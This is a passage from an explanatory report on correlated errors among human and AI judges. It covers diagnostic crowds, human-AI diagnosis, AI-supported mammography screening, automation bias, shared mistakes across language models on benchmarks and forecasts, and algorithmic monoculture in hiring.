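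Each diagnosis earned one point if it came first on a person's list, half a point if it came second, a third of a point if it came third, and so on. Suppose one doctor lists pneumonia, pulmonary embolism and heart failure, and another lists pulmonary embolism and then pleurisy. Pulmonary embolism gets 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 points, pneumonia gets 1, pleurisy gets 1/2 and heart failure gets 1/3. Pulmonary embolism heads the group's list, although the first doctor thought pneumonia more likely. An individual or a group counted as correct if any of their top three diagnoses matched one the case's author had given.

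Individuals were correct in 62.5% of cases, groups of two in 75.0%, groups of five in 80.3% and groups of nine in 85.6%. Seniority made little difference among doctors working alone, with residents and fellows scoring 65.5% and senior doctors 63.9%. Medical students scored 55.8%.

These gains are large but smaller than independent errors would allow. If nine people each missed the diagnosis 37.5% of the time independently, all nine would miss it about once in 7,000 cases. The groups of nine failed on one case in seven. Accuracy rose to 89.6% when the top five diagnoses counted, so in some of the failed cases a member had listed the right diagnosis but it had not earned enough points. Many of the other failed cases were presumably hard for nearly everybody, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

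The scoring may also have favoured the groups, because a doctor who submits only one diagnosis has one chance of being right, while a group's list usually contains three. Barnett and colleagues checked this with a stricter version that took one diagnosis from each person and counted only the group's first choice. Groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points.

In the study's best-known result, Barnett and colleagues compared individual specialists with groups of doctors from other fields on 166 cases in the specialists' own fields, such as cardiology cases for cardiologists. The specialists were correct in 66.3% of cases, pairs of doctors from other fields in 77.7%, and groups of nine in 85.5%.

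The study is good evidence that several opinions can be worth more than one expert opinion. It is weaker evidence about the value of expertise, because the specialists scored hardly better than individual doctors from other fields, who were right 63.9% of the time. A written case already contains the findings its author thought relevant, and part of a specialist's advantage may be knowing which findings to look for. The study also compared groups of non-specialists with single specialists. A group of specialists might have done better than either.

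### Doctors and language models together

Six years later, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, added language models to the groups. They used 2,133 text-only cases from Human Dx, with 40,762 ranked lists of diagnoses from physicians. They also had five models (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4) rank the five most probable diagnoses for each case.

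Doctors and models often use different words for the same illness, so software first matched every answer to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary. Each diagnosis then received points based on its rank, as in the 2019 study, multiplied by a weight for the doctor or model that proposed it. Zöller and colleagues set the weights using a fifth of the cases and measured accuracy on the rest.

Every judge started with a weight of 1 and gained more by being right when others were wrong. For each training case a judge got right, that judge's weight rose by the fraction of the group that got it wrong. In a group of four, a judge gained 3/4 for being the only one right and nothing when all four were right. Each model had its own weight, but the physicians shared one because most of them had solved too few cases for individual weights.

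On average, a physician listed the correct diagnosis among the top five in 51% of cases. The five models ranged from 46% to 66%, and groups of five physicians reached 78%. The 51% is not comparable with the earlier 62.5% because the 2019 study used different scoring. A physician combined with any of the five models did better than either alone. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually improved a group slightly.

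The published error rates show where the gains came from. For a single physician and a single model, they imply roughly the following:

| Who lists the correct diagnosis, per 100 cases | With the best model | With the weakest model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 41 | 31 |
| Only the model | 25 | 15 |
| Only the physician | 10 | 20 |
| Neither | 24 | 34 |
| Neither, if errors were independent | 17 | 26 |

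The physician listed the right diagnosis in 51% of cases overall, but in only 30% of the cases that the best model missed. The physician's errors had a correlation of about 0.3 with those of both the best and the weakest model. The best model listed the right diagnosis in 51% of the cases that the physician missed. A perfect method of combining their lists would have included the right diagnosis in about 76% of cases, compared with 66% for the best model alone.

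Groups of five physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 55% to 65% of the cases that a model missed, while the models listed it in only 17% to 32% of the cases that the groups missed.

Zöller and colleagues also found that when two judges were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong diagnosis if both were models than if one was a model and the other a physician. With tens of thousands of possible diagnoses, a few correct votes can win when the wrong answers are scattered, as in Abreu and colleagues' artificial world, but wrong answers are harder to outvote when several judges share them.

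The cases were not a representative sample of medical practice, because Human Dx's editors choose them partly for their teaching value. This probably leaves out many simple cases and some very difficult ones, so Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they found as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect.

### Stronger models

The five models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the result depends considerably on which model is used. In the table, only the physician supplied the answer in 20 out of 100 cases when paired with the weakest model, but in just 10 when paired with the best. Zöller and colleagues also found that the best model gained least from human help.

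Later models have moved further ahead of individual doctors. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, described several comparisons in August 2026. In one, OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases, while twenty internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. Microsoft's diagnostic panel, which a later section describes, also did far better than doctors working without colleagues or reference books. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that in ordinary primary care, a clinical AI system called Doctorina put the right diagnosis first more often than each of eight physicians, by between 7 and 47 percentage points. Each of these eight comparisons used only about 30 cases.

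Whether a doctor can still correct such a model depends on how often the doctor is right when the model is wrong. Suppose the model is right in 60 of 100 cases and the doctor in 16. If their errors were independent, the doctor would be right in about 6 of the 40 cases the model missed. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, as in Zöller and colleagues' data, the doctor would be right in about 1. That doctor would also be wrong in about 45 of the 60 cases the model got right, so nearly all of the doctor's objections would be of no use.

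This calculation is probably too pessimistic about doctors. It assumes that they work out a diagnosis alone, but checking a proposed diagnosis can be easier than finding one. They can also examine the patient again or order another test, which gives them evidence that the model lacked. Several doctors may help where one does not. *Human-AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* describes an experiment in which models improved particularly when they received the pooled lists of several doctors, although all of these doctors were residents. Still, a single unaided opinion from an average doctor, which was a useful check on GPT-4, is likely to be a much poorer check on the models of late 2026.

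### Two readers for each mammogram

Second opinions were routine in breast screening long before language models existed. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). In Germany they read independently, and a consensus conference may settle difficult cases, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Even so, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Double reading also takes a lot of radiologists' time, although radiologists are in short supply and most mammograms show no cancer.

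A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether an AI program could decide which breast cancer screening examinations needed a second radiologist (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, the AI program, Transpara, first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of that group's examinations.

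The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots on the image, but it hid the marks at first, and the radiologists were told to display them only at the end of their reading. A radiologist read every examination, and only radiologists could recall a woman for further tests.

The researchers then waited two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due. These are the best available measure of what screening missed, although some developed after the screening or were not visible at the time. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the rates, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of cases.

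| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, with 44% fewer readings and nearly the same number of false alarms. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 51%. Most of the additional cancers were small, and most of the invasive ones had not spread to the lymph nodes.

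The evidence on interval cancers is less decisive. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, but the uncertainty ranges from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they did. As Gommers told Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the trial was too small to show that AI lowered the rate.

The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers in the following two years. Most of the additional cancers would therefore presumably have been found at the next screening or later, and some might never have harmed anyone. Finding a cancer earlier can still be valuable, but MASAI has not shown how much these women benefited.

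For more than nine in ten women in the AI-supported group, MASAI replaced the second radiologist with a program that had learned to read images in a different way. That may be why the group had more cancers detected with fewer human readings. But the program also determined how many radiologists read each scan, gave them a risk estimate and marked suspicious spots, and the trial's results cannot separate these effects.

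In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, the radiologists did not see the AI's results. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both differences could be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's larger gain might come from different software or from giving radiologists the AI's information while they read. The two trials had different designs, so the comparison does not show that sharing the AI's answer is better than hiding it.

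A newer version of an AI model can get better at flagging the cancers radiologists already find without getting better at flagging the ones they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a later one on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found. Both are useful as second readers, because only about a tenth of all examinations are meant to receive the highest score.

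The MASAI results may also hint at a shared weakness. Screening found more cancers of most types in the AI-supported group than in the control group, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues mention an earlier study that did not find lower AI scores for this type.

A much larger trial, involving nearly 700,000 women over three years, is now starting in England, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It will test whether software can replace the second human reader at 30 screening sites, according to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026). The trial will not relieve the immediate shortage of radiologists, as the Royal College of Radiologists points out in *Real potential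 but not a quick fix*.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

A radiologist who has already seen the AI's score is no longer an independent second judge. Hernström and colleagues intended this in MASAI because they wanted to create what they call a "beneficial bias". Knowing that cancer is rare among low-scoring images should lead radiologists to raise fewer false alarms, and knowing that it is common among high-scoring images should make them look harder.

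The danger is that the program will give a low score to an image that shows a cancer, giving the only radiologist who reads it a reason to expect nothing. If this had happened often, interval cancers should have increased, and they did not. The radiologists also did not simply follow the program's scores. They had instructions to recall women with roughly the top 1% of risk scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

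Deference did more damage in a trial with language models, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT or ignore it. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases.

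The physicians whose advice contained errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnoses were also less accurate, by a wider margin of 18.3 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the faulty advice lowered reasoning scores on the other three by about 23 points. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the advice may have been greater.

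The trial had no group without AI, so the harm is hard to measure exactly. Part of the gap must come from correct advice helping the other physicians. The researchers also planted errors in half of the cases, many more than a good model would make. Still, the trial shows that training and the freedom to ignore the advice were not enough to make these physicians reliable checkers.

Stronger systems have the same problem to some degree. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that a medical AI agent that can draw on outside evidence helped physicians correct wrong diagnoses, especially of very rare diseases, but that the physicians sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion.

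People can also trust good advice too little. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, four of them medical. The tasks included recognising skin cancer, spotting growths during a colonoscopy and detecting faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person's first answer, the person switched only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their correct answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong.

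The people in these datasets were more stubborn than deferential, while the physicians who used ChatGPT were often misled. The tasks may explain part of the difference. Whether a spot is cancerous is a yes-or-no question, and a dermatologist will already have a view on it. In an open-ended case, the doctor may have no firm diagnosis, and a language model offers a fluent argument for one. *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis* (Kim, Wihl and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with six inexperienced radiology residents, who gave the correct diagnosis in 60 of the 73 cases where a chatbot's answer included it.

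Kim and colleagues' study shows another way a second opinion can lose its independence. The chatbot could not see the brain scans, so it relied on the residents' descriptions. In 9.2% of cases, the descriptions contained an error, such as the wrong position for an abnormality. A model that works from such a description has the same faulty information as the person it is supposed to check, much as the intelligence agencies all had Curveball's reports.

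AI advice can make people's mistakes less alike, as it did in a cancer-diagnosis experiment described in *Tool and Trainer* (2025). Participants without AI were right 67.8% of the time, and voting in committees raised this to 70.5%. If their errors had been independent, voting would have raised it to 75.6%, so the committees achieved about a third of the possible gain. Participants who had AI help during the task were more accurate, shared fewer errors and gained more from voting. The AI probably corrected many of the mistakes that people had in common and left the more individual ones. Wrong advice on a case could instead lead people to make the same mistake.

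### Keeping the judgements apart

Berger and colleagues propose a simple method, the hybrid confirmation tree, to stop people from deferring to the AI or dismissing it. A person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing any AI advice. The researchers tested the method by recombining the recorded decisions in their ten datasets. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

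The tree does better than advice because it settles more disagreements between the AI and the first person correctly. In 100 typical cases, the two disagree in about 34, and the AI is right in 21 of those. People who receive advice switch to the correct answer in about 7 of the 21 and keep their own correct answer in about 10 of the other 13, so they end up right in 17 or 18 of the 34. The second person in the tree agrees with the AI in about 15 of the 21 cases where it is right and rejects its answer in about 6 of the 13 where it is wrong, which makes 21 correct decisions out of 34.

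The tree did better than advice overall because the AI was usually right, but when the AI was wrong, the tree did worse by about 12 percentage points. One reason is that the first person and the AI can make the same mistake, which the tree then accepts without further review. Another is that the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, presumably because cases that mislead the AI tend to mislead people too.

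For a yes-or-no question, the tree gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but it needs the second person only when the first person and the AI disagree. This happened in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. As in any majority vote, two weaker judges can outvote a stronger one. If errors are independent, two people who are each right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 77% of the time reach a correct majority in 81% of cases. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the majority is right in only 89% of cases, so the hospital would do better to follow the AI. Disagreement would still be a useful reason to order another test instead of settling the question by vote.

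The doctor and the model each need to form an opinion before seeing the other's, because a model can defer to a doctor too. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians work with a customised AI system that gave its own diagnosis and then wrote a comparison of the two opinions. Accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources.

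Although instructed to reason independently, the AI often repeated what the clinician had written. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that, in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI went second and 3% of the time when it went first. A doctor who shows a model a diagnosis and asks for a second opinion may therefore get the same diagnosis back. This is easier to prevent with a model than with a colleague, because the doctor can start a new conversation with the same model and describe the case without the diagnosis.

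## Language models from different developers answering the same questions

A doctor who wants a second opinion on a model's diagnosis can also ask a model from another company. Companies build their models separately, much as the teams in the software experiments wrote their programs separately. To test whether this makes the models' opinions independent, researchers have given many models the same questions and compared their mistakes.

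### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards that rank models on multiple-choice questions. Stanford University's Helm supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with four options each. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

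Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On Helm, pairs matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm exceeded the chance rate.

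On Helm, more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong option. In the study's regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies did so about 60% of the time, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate did so about 74% of the time. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, a shared company added 7 points and a shared base architecture added 8, while the same increase in both models' accuracy added about 5.

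The chance rate of 33% is probably too low, because it assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive. If one tempting option on every question draws 75% of the wrong answers and the other two draw 15% and 10%, two models with independent errors will pick the same wrong option 59.5% of the time when both are wrong (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10²), which is close to the Helm figure. Tempting options might also explain part of the effect of accuracy, since the questions that strong models still get wrong may be mostly those that have one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others and that their measure ignores this.

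Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that uses all of the answers. An older measure, error consistency, counts how often two models are both right or both wrong and subtracts the agreement that their accuracies would produce by chance. It treats two models that are always wrong as perfectly similar, even if they never give the same wrong answer. The new measure, called CAPA, counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also takes account of how much probability each model gives to each option, so a model that narrowly prefers A and one that narrowly prefers B count as fairly similar. The formula is

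CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 60% of ten-option questions right. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 36% of questions and both would give the same wrong answer on 1.8% (0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 9), so they would agree on 37.8%. If they instead agree on 69%, CAPA is about 0.5, or half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

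Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result, but the studies overlap because both used the Hugging Face leaderboard.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) found an exception when it tested twelve newer models on commonsense questions containing a trap. The pairs with the most similar failures were all weaker open models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was in each of the five least similar pairs. But weaker models fail more often, so they would fail together more often even if their errors were independent. The study's joint failure rates do not correct for this, so it is weak evidence against the trend.

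### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Answering multiple-choice leaderboard questions is very different from making a professional decision. The Colombian law benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) is somewhat closer. Law students and the project's legal staff wrote 1,042 questions, and specialists in the relevant areas of law reviewed them. Of these, 305 were multiple-choice with four options. Fifteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, answered them without internet access.

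| Who answers the 305 questions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Weakest model | 57.7% |
| Average of the fifteen models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of the fifteen models | 84.3% |
| Best model | 90.5% |

The majority vote did better than eleven of the fifteen models, so it would have helped someone who didn't know which model to trust. But it got about 19 fewer answers right than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, did alone.

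The fifteen models failed on many of the same questions, and those that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If they had made their errors independently, at the same accuracies, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. So although the eleven mediocre models could outvote the four good ones, their weakness alone cannot explain why the vote lost to the best model.

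At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7%. Manrique and colleagues take the 98.4% to mean that the group as a whole "knows" the answer but that no method of combining the votes recovers it. Some of the lone correct answers must reflect knowledge, but the figure doesn't show how many, so it is not an estimate of the accuracy that a better way of combining answers could reach.

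The ten hardest questions, which at most one model answered correctly, give some idea of what the models had in common. Two referred to a document that the models had not received. One depended on a 2024 court ruling that was apparently too recent for their training data. In two others the correct option was "both" or "none", and the models tended to choose a more concrete answer. One question was faulty, with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The rest included an ambiguous question and one on which legal scholars disagree.

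Few of these failures seem to come from a false belief about Colombian law that all the models had learned. A lawyer with a library could have answered several of the questions by looking up the document or the ruling, and perhaps the models could have too if they had been able to search. Fifteen models without the document are like the intelligence agencies that all relied on Curveball, because consulting one more adds no evidence.

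Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answers. The strongest models from different companies formed a cluster, and Claude Opus 4.5 resembled Gemini more than it resembled Claude Sonnet, which has the same developer. This is weaker evidence of shared errors than it seems, because the grouping used all answers, including the correct ones. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions, even if they never get the same question wrong.

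### Estimates and forecasts

Errors in numerical answers can cancel when they fall on opposite sides of the truth, so combining several models' answers is more likely to help. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this on Fermi questions, which ask for estimates of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Fifteen small and medium-sized open models each answered 529 questions hundreds of times. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of +1 and one ten times too low, −1.

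The average errors of two different models on the same questions had a correlation of 0.83. A few questions with enormous answers inflated this figure, and methods less sensitive to them gave about 0.65. The models tended to be wrong in the same direction, so averaging their answers removed little of the error. Teams of five different models of similar accuracy did 6.6% better than teams of copies of each one. None of the 4,928 mixtures the researchers tried was significantly better than a team of copies of its best member.

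All fifteen models overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated larger ones. People's judgements of size also drift towards the middle of the range. But this tendency accounted for only about a sixth of the error that repeated answers from one model had in common, and the models' errors remained just as closely correlated after the researchers corrected for it. Mistakes in the answer key did not explain much either. These models were weak, each coming within a factor of about three of the right answer on only 12% to 34% of the questions, and stronger models might behave differently.

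Forecasting lets researchers compare models with people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The events had already been decided. Spiro measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

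The three models scored between 0.161 and 0.183 (lower is better), while the combined forecast of the Metaculus users scored 0.084. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Based on the published figures, averaging the three models' forecasts would have given a score of about 0.15, slightly better than the best model but still much worse than the Metaculus users' combined forecast.

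The comparison was unequal. Each question had at least twenty human forecasters, who could follow the news and change their minds, while the models received only the question and some background. But the models may have learned some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probable leaks because all three models were extremely confident and correct. Without those questions, the models' scores worsened to between 0.212 and 0.248, and the correlation hardly changed. This filter is too strict, though, because it also removes questions that the models simply forecast well.

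GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and much stronger models have replaced them. According to Spiro, AI forecasters improved steadily in Metaculus's own tournaments in 2024 and 2025 but stayed behind the site's best human forecasters. The gap on the 568 questions is therefore a poor guide to how a late-2026 model would do against the same crowd.

Spiro compares the correlation of 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for members of human crowds, citing a 2014 study by Mannes and colleagues, and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". The comparison is doubtful because Spiro did not measure the correlation between individual people on these questions, and on yes-or-no questions the outcome pushes the correlation up. For example, two forecasters might each miss the true probability by about ten percentage points, independently of one another, on events that all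 have a 50% chance. Both forecasts would be far too low when an event happens and far too high when it doesn't, so the correlation between their errors would be 0.96.

Errors are probably also correlated more strongly than 0.1 to 0.3 within some groups of human experts. Professional economists study the same official statistics, and an unexpected recession surprises nearly all of them. A correlation of 0.77 means that consulting all three models improved the forecast very little, but it does not show that three economists or three Metaculus users would have improved it much more.

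### Hard questions or shared flaws

When two models fail the same multiple-choice question, they may have the same defect, or the question may be so hard that almost anybody would fail. In August 2026, Zinner tried to separate these explanations in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, using the answers of 395 models to 27,842 questions.

The raw similarity was high, with a median CAPA of 0.498. Zinner then fitted an item-response model, a statistical tool from educational testing that estimates how able each language model is, how hard each question is, and how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones. It uses these estimates to predict each model's chance of answering each question correctly. If two models still failed together more often than predicted, something other than difficulty would have to explain it. After the predictions were subtracted from the actual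 results, the median correlation between models was −0.018, or practically zero.

Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to be included, so Zinner also gave 1,500 new questions to a fixed panel of ten models. In this panel, a small dependence remained after the adjustment (0.068, where 0 means none). Most of the joint failure in both datasets was consistent with shared difficulty.

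Goel and colleagues had concluded that difficulty was not an important factor, because the models in their data were only slightly more similar on harder questions. The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Goel and colleagues asked why similarity rises with accuracy, and found that harder questions did not account for the rise. Zinner asked why models are so similar in the first place. Difficulty could explain most of the similarity among models in general without explaining why stronger models are more alike than weaker ones.

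Zinner's result weakens the claim that the language models share hidden flaws. Judges with nothing in common will still fail together on hard cases, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. High agreement on wrong answers is therefore not enough to show that different companies' models have the same defect.

If most of the models get a question wrong, a majority vote can't give the right answer, whether the cause is a common defect or a hard question. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) reports a test of models that could search the web, in which five runs with different models all failed on the same 244 of the 423 questions. No method of choosing among the five answers could have helped on those questions.

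The item-response method also cannot detect a flaw that all the models share, because it estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers and counts a question as hard if most models get it wrong. If every model had learned the same false flood formula, every question that depended on the formula would look hard, and the adjustment for difficulty would remove the evidence of the shared flaw. The method can still reveal a flaw that only some of the models share.

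Researchers need a judge that isn't a language model to tell whether a question is hard for everybody or only for language models. Zöller and colleagues' medical data suggest that both kinds of question exist. Physicians did much worse than usual on the cases that the best model missed, so many of those cases were hard for physicians too. But physicians still listed the right diagnosis in 30% of them, and in those cases a physician could have corrected the model. A water authority that consulted three models about a flood estimate would need to know which kind of question it had, because a hydrologist could help if the estimate was hard only for the models, but the authority would need better rainfall records if it was hard for everyone.

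The models' errors on the Fermi estimates were mostly in the same direction, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain them. If the questions were merely hard, one would expect some guesses to be too high and others too low, and averaging would help. Something in the questions, or in what the models had learned, skewed their estimates.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, dealt with the other weakness of the multiple-choice studies, which is that some wrong options attract many models. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models. Pairs still gave the same wrong answer more often than these estimates predicted. But the calculation used each model's overall error rate and ignored differences in difficulty between questions,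 which again probably explain part of the excess.

### Where shared errors could come from

Even if most joint failures happen because the questions are hard, the rest may matter in a high-stakes decision, and the right precautions would depend on their cause. Researchers have suggested three causes, each with only indirect evidence.

The most obvious possible cause of these shared errors is shared training data. All large language models learn from much of the same public text, which contains the same popular mistakes. Abreu and colleagues used an artificial world to show how a widespread misconception can become a model's answer. Spiro offers limited evidence from real forecasts. On questions decided before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, human forecasters were too optimistic or pessimistic about the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. The people could not have copied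 the models, so the models may have picked up the bias from human writing. But the correlation rests on only five subject areas, and it disappeared on later questions. None of these studies trained otherwise identical models on different texts and compared their mistakes, which would be a convincing test.

Similar training methods could also make models more alike. After a model has learned from text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Goel and colleagues found that the tendency for more accurate models to be more alike was stronger among models with this further training. They also looked at models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual architecture, or internal design, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models differ. Kim and colleagues, however, found that models with the same architecture shared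 more errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič, who studied far fewer models, did not detect greater similarity within a model family.

A third possible reason for shared errors is that one model was copied from another. A developer can start from another company's published model or train a new model on that model's answers. The name sometimes reveals the first practice, as with Nvidia's Llama 3.3 Nemotron, a version of Meta's Llama and one of the fifteen models in the Colombian study. On Helm, Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. Difficult questions or shared training data can hardly explain such close agreement, and one model may well derive from the other, but nobody has shown this.

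Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep copying from distorting their results. This excludes copying within a company but not between companies. Zinner found that models that failed alike rarely grouped by developer. The number of developers represented on a panel is therefore a poor measure of how many independent opinions it contains.

Tieman and Markou propose a way to look for hidden similarity between models without knowing how the models were trained. They collected each model's answers to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file-compression program, which saves space by finding repeated patterns. If two models' texts take up much less space when compressed together than separately, the texts share many patterns. The researchers corrected for similar character frequencies, then compared the results with the models' mistakes on ten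 unrelated tests.

Pairs of models that shared fewer patterns also shared fewer mistakes. The excess of shared wrong answers over chance was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar, on a scale where 1 would be complete agreement. Comparing patterns requires only samples of text, so it might help someone choose models for a panel. However, the relationship is fairly weak, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would predict.

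### Many institutions using one model

Correlated errors also matter when nobody is trying to combine opinions. Suppose ten water authorities each assess one dam, and each assessment has a 5% chance of being badly wrong. The average number of wrong assessments is 0.5, whether or not the errors are correlated. If the authorities work independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one assessment is wrong and almost no chance that all ten are. If all ten use one model, and its errors come from a formula that fails throughout the region, there is a 95% chance that every assessment is sound and a 5% chance that every one is wrong. A country can repair one dam more easily than ten, and if all ten assessments are wrong, there is no sound assessment of a nearby dam to make anyone suspicious.

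Economists and computer scientists call this situation algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting one crop everywhere. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that it can do harm even without a disaster. They considered several firms hiring from the same applicants, each using either its own judgement or a common algorithm. The firms can hire worse employees overall when they all use the algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any one firm's judgement. If the algorithm underrates a good applicant, that applicant loses the chance of a job at every firm, whereas firms judging separately would probably not all make the same mistake.

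Kim and colleagues tested this idea in a simulated job market. They had 20 models rate how well each of 60 real CVs suited each of 30 real job descriptions, and people rated a quarter of the combinations for comparison. In the first simulation, all firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interviews. If 20 firms each chose a quarter of applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get none (0.75²⁰). With 20 different models, about 20% got none.

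Using different models helped a great deal, but it still left many more applicants without an interview than independent choices would have. Some applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and good judges would agree in rejecting them, so not all of this difference is error.

The second simulation let applicants choose among offers, with one vacancy per firm. As the theory predicts, the applicants whom people had rated highest were least likely to find jobs when all firms used one model. Applicants who did find a job in that case got one nearer the top of their own list, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose. The firms did best when each used a recent model from one of five developers. The errors of these models were more alike than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. The simulation therefore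 gives no general reason to prefer a varied set of poor models to a few good ones.

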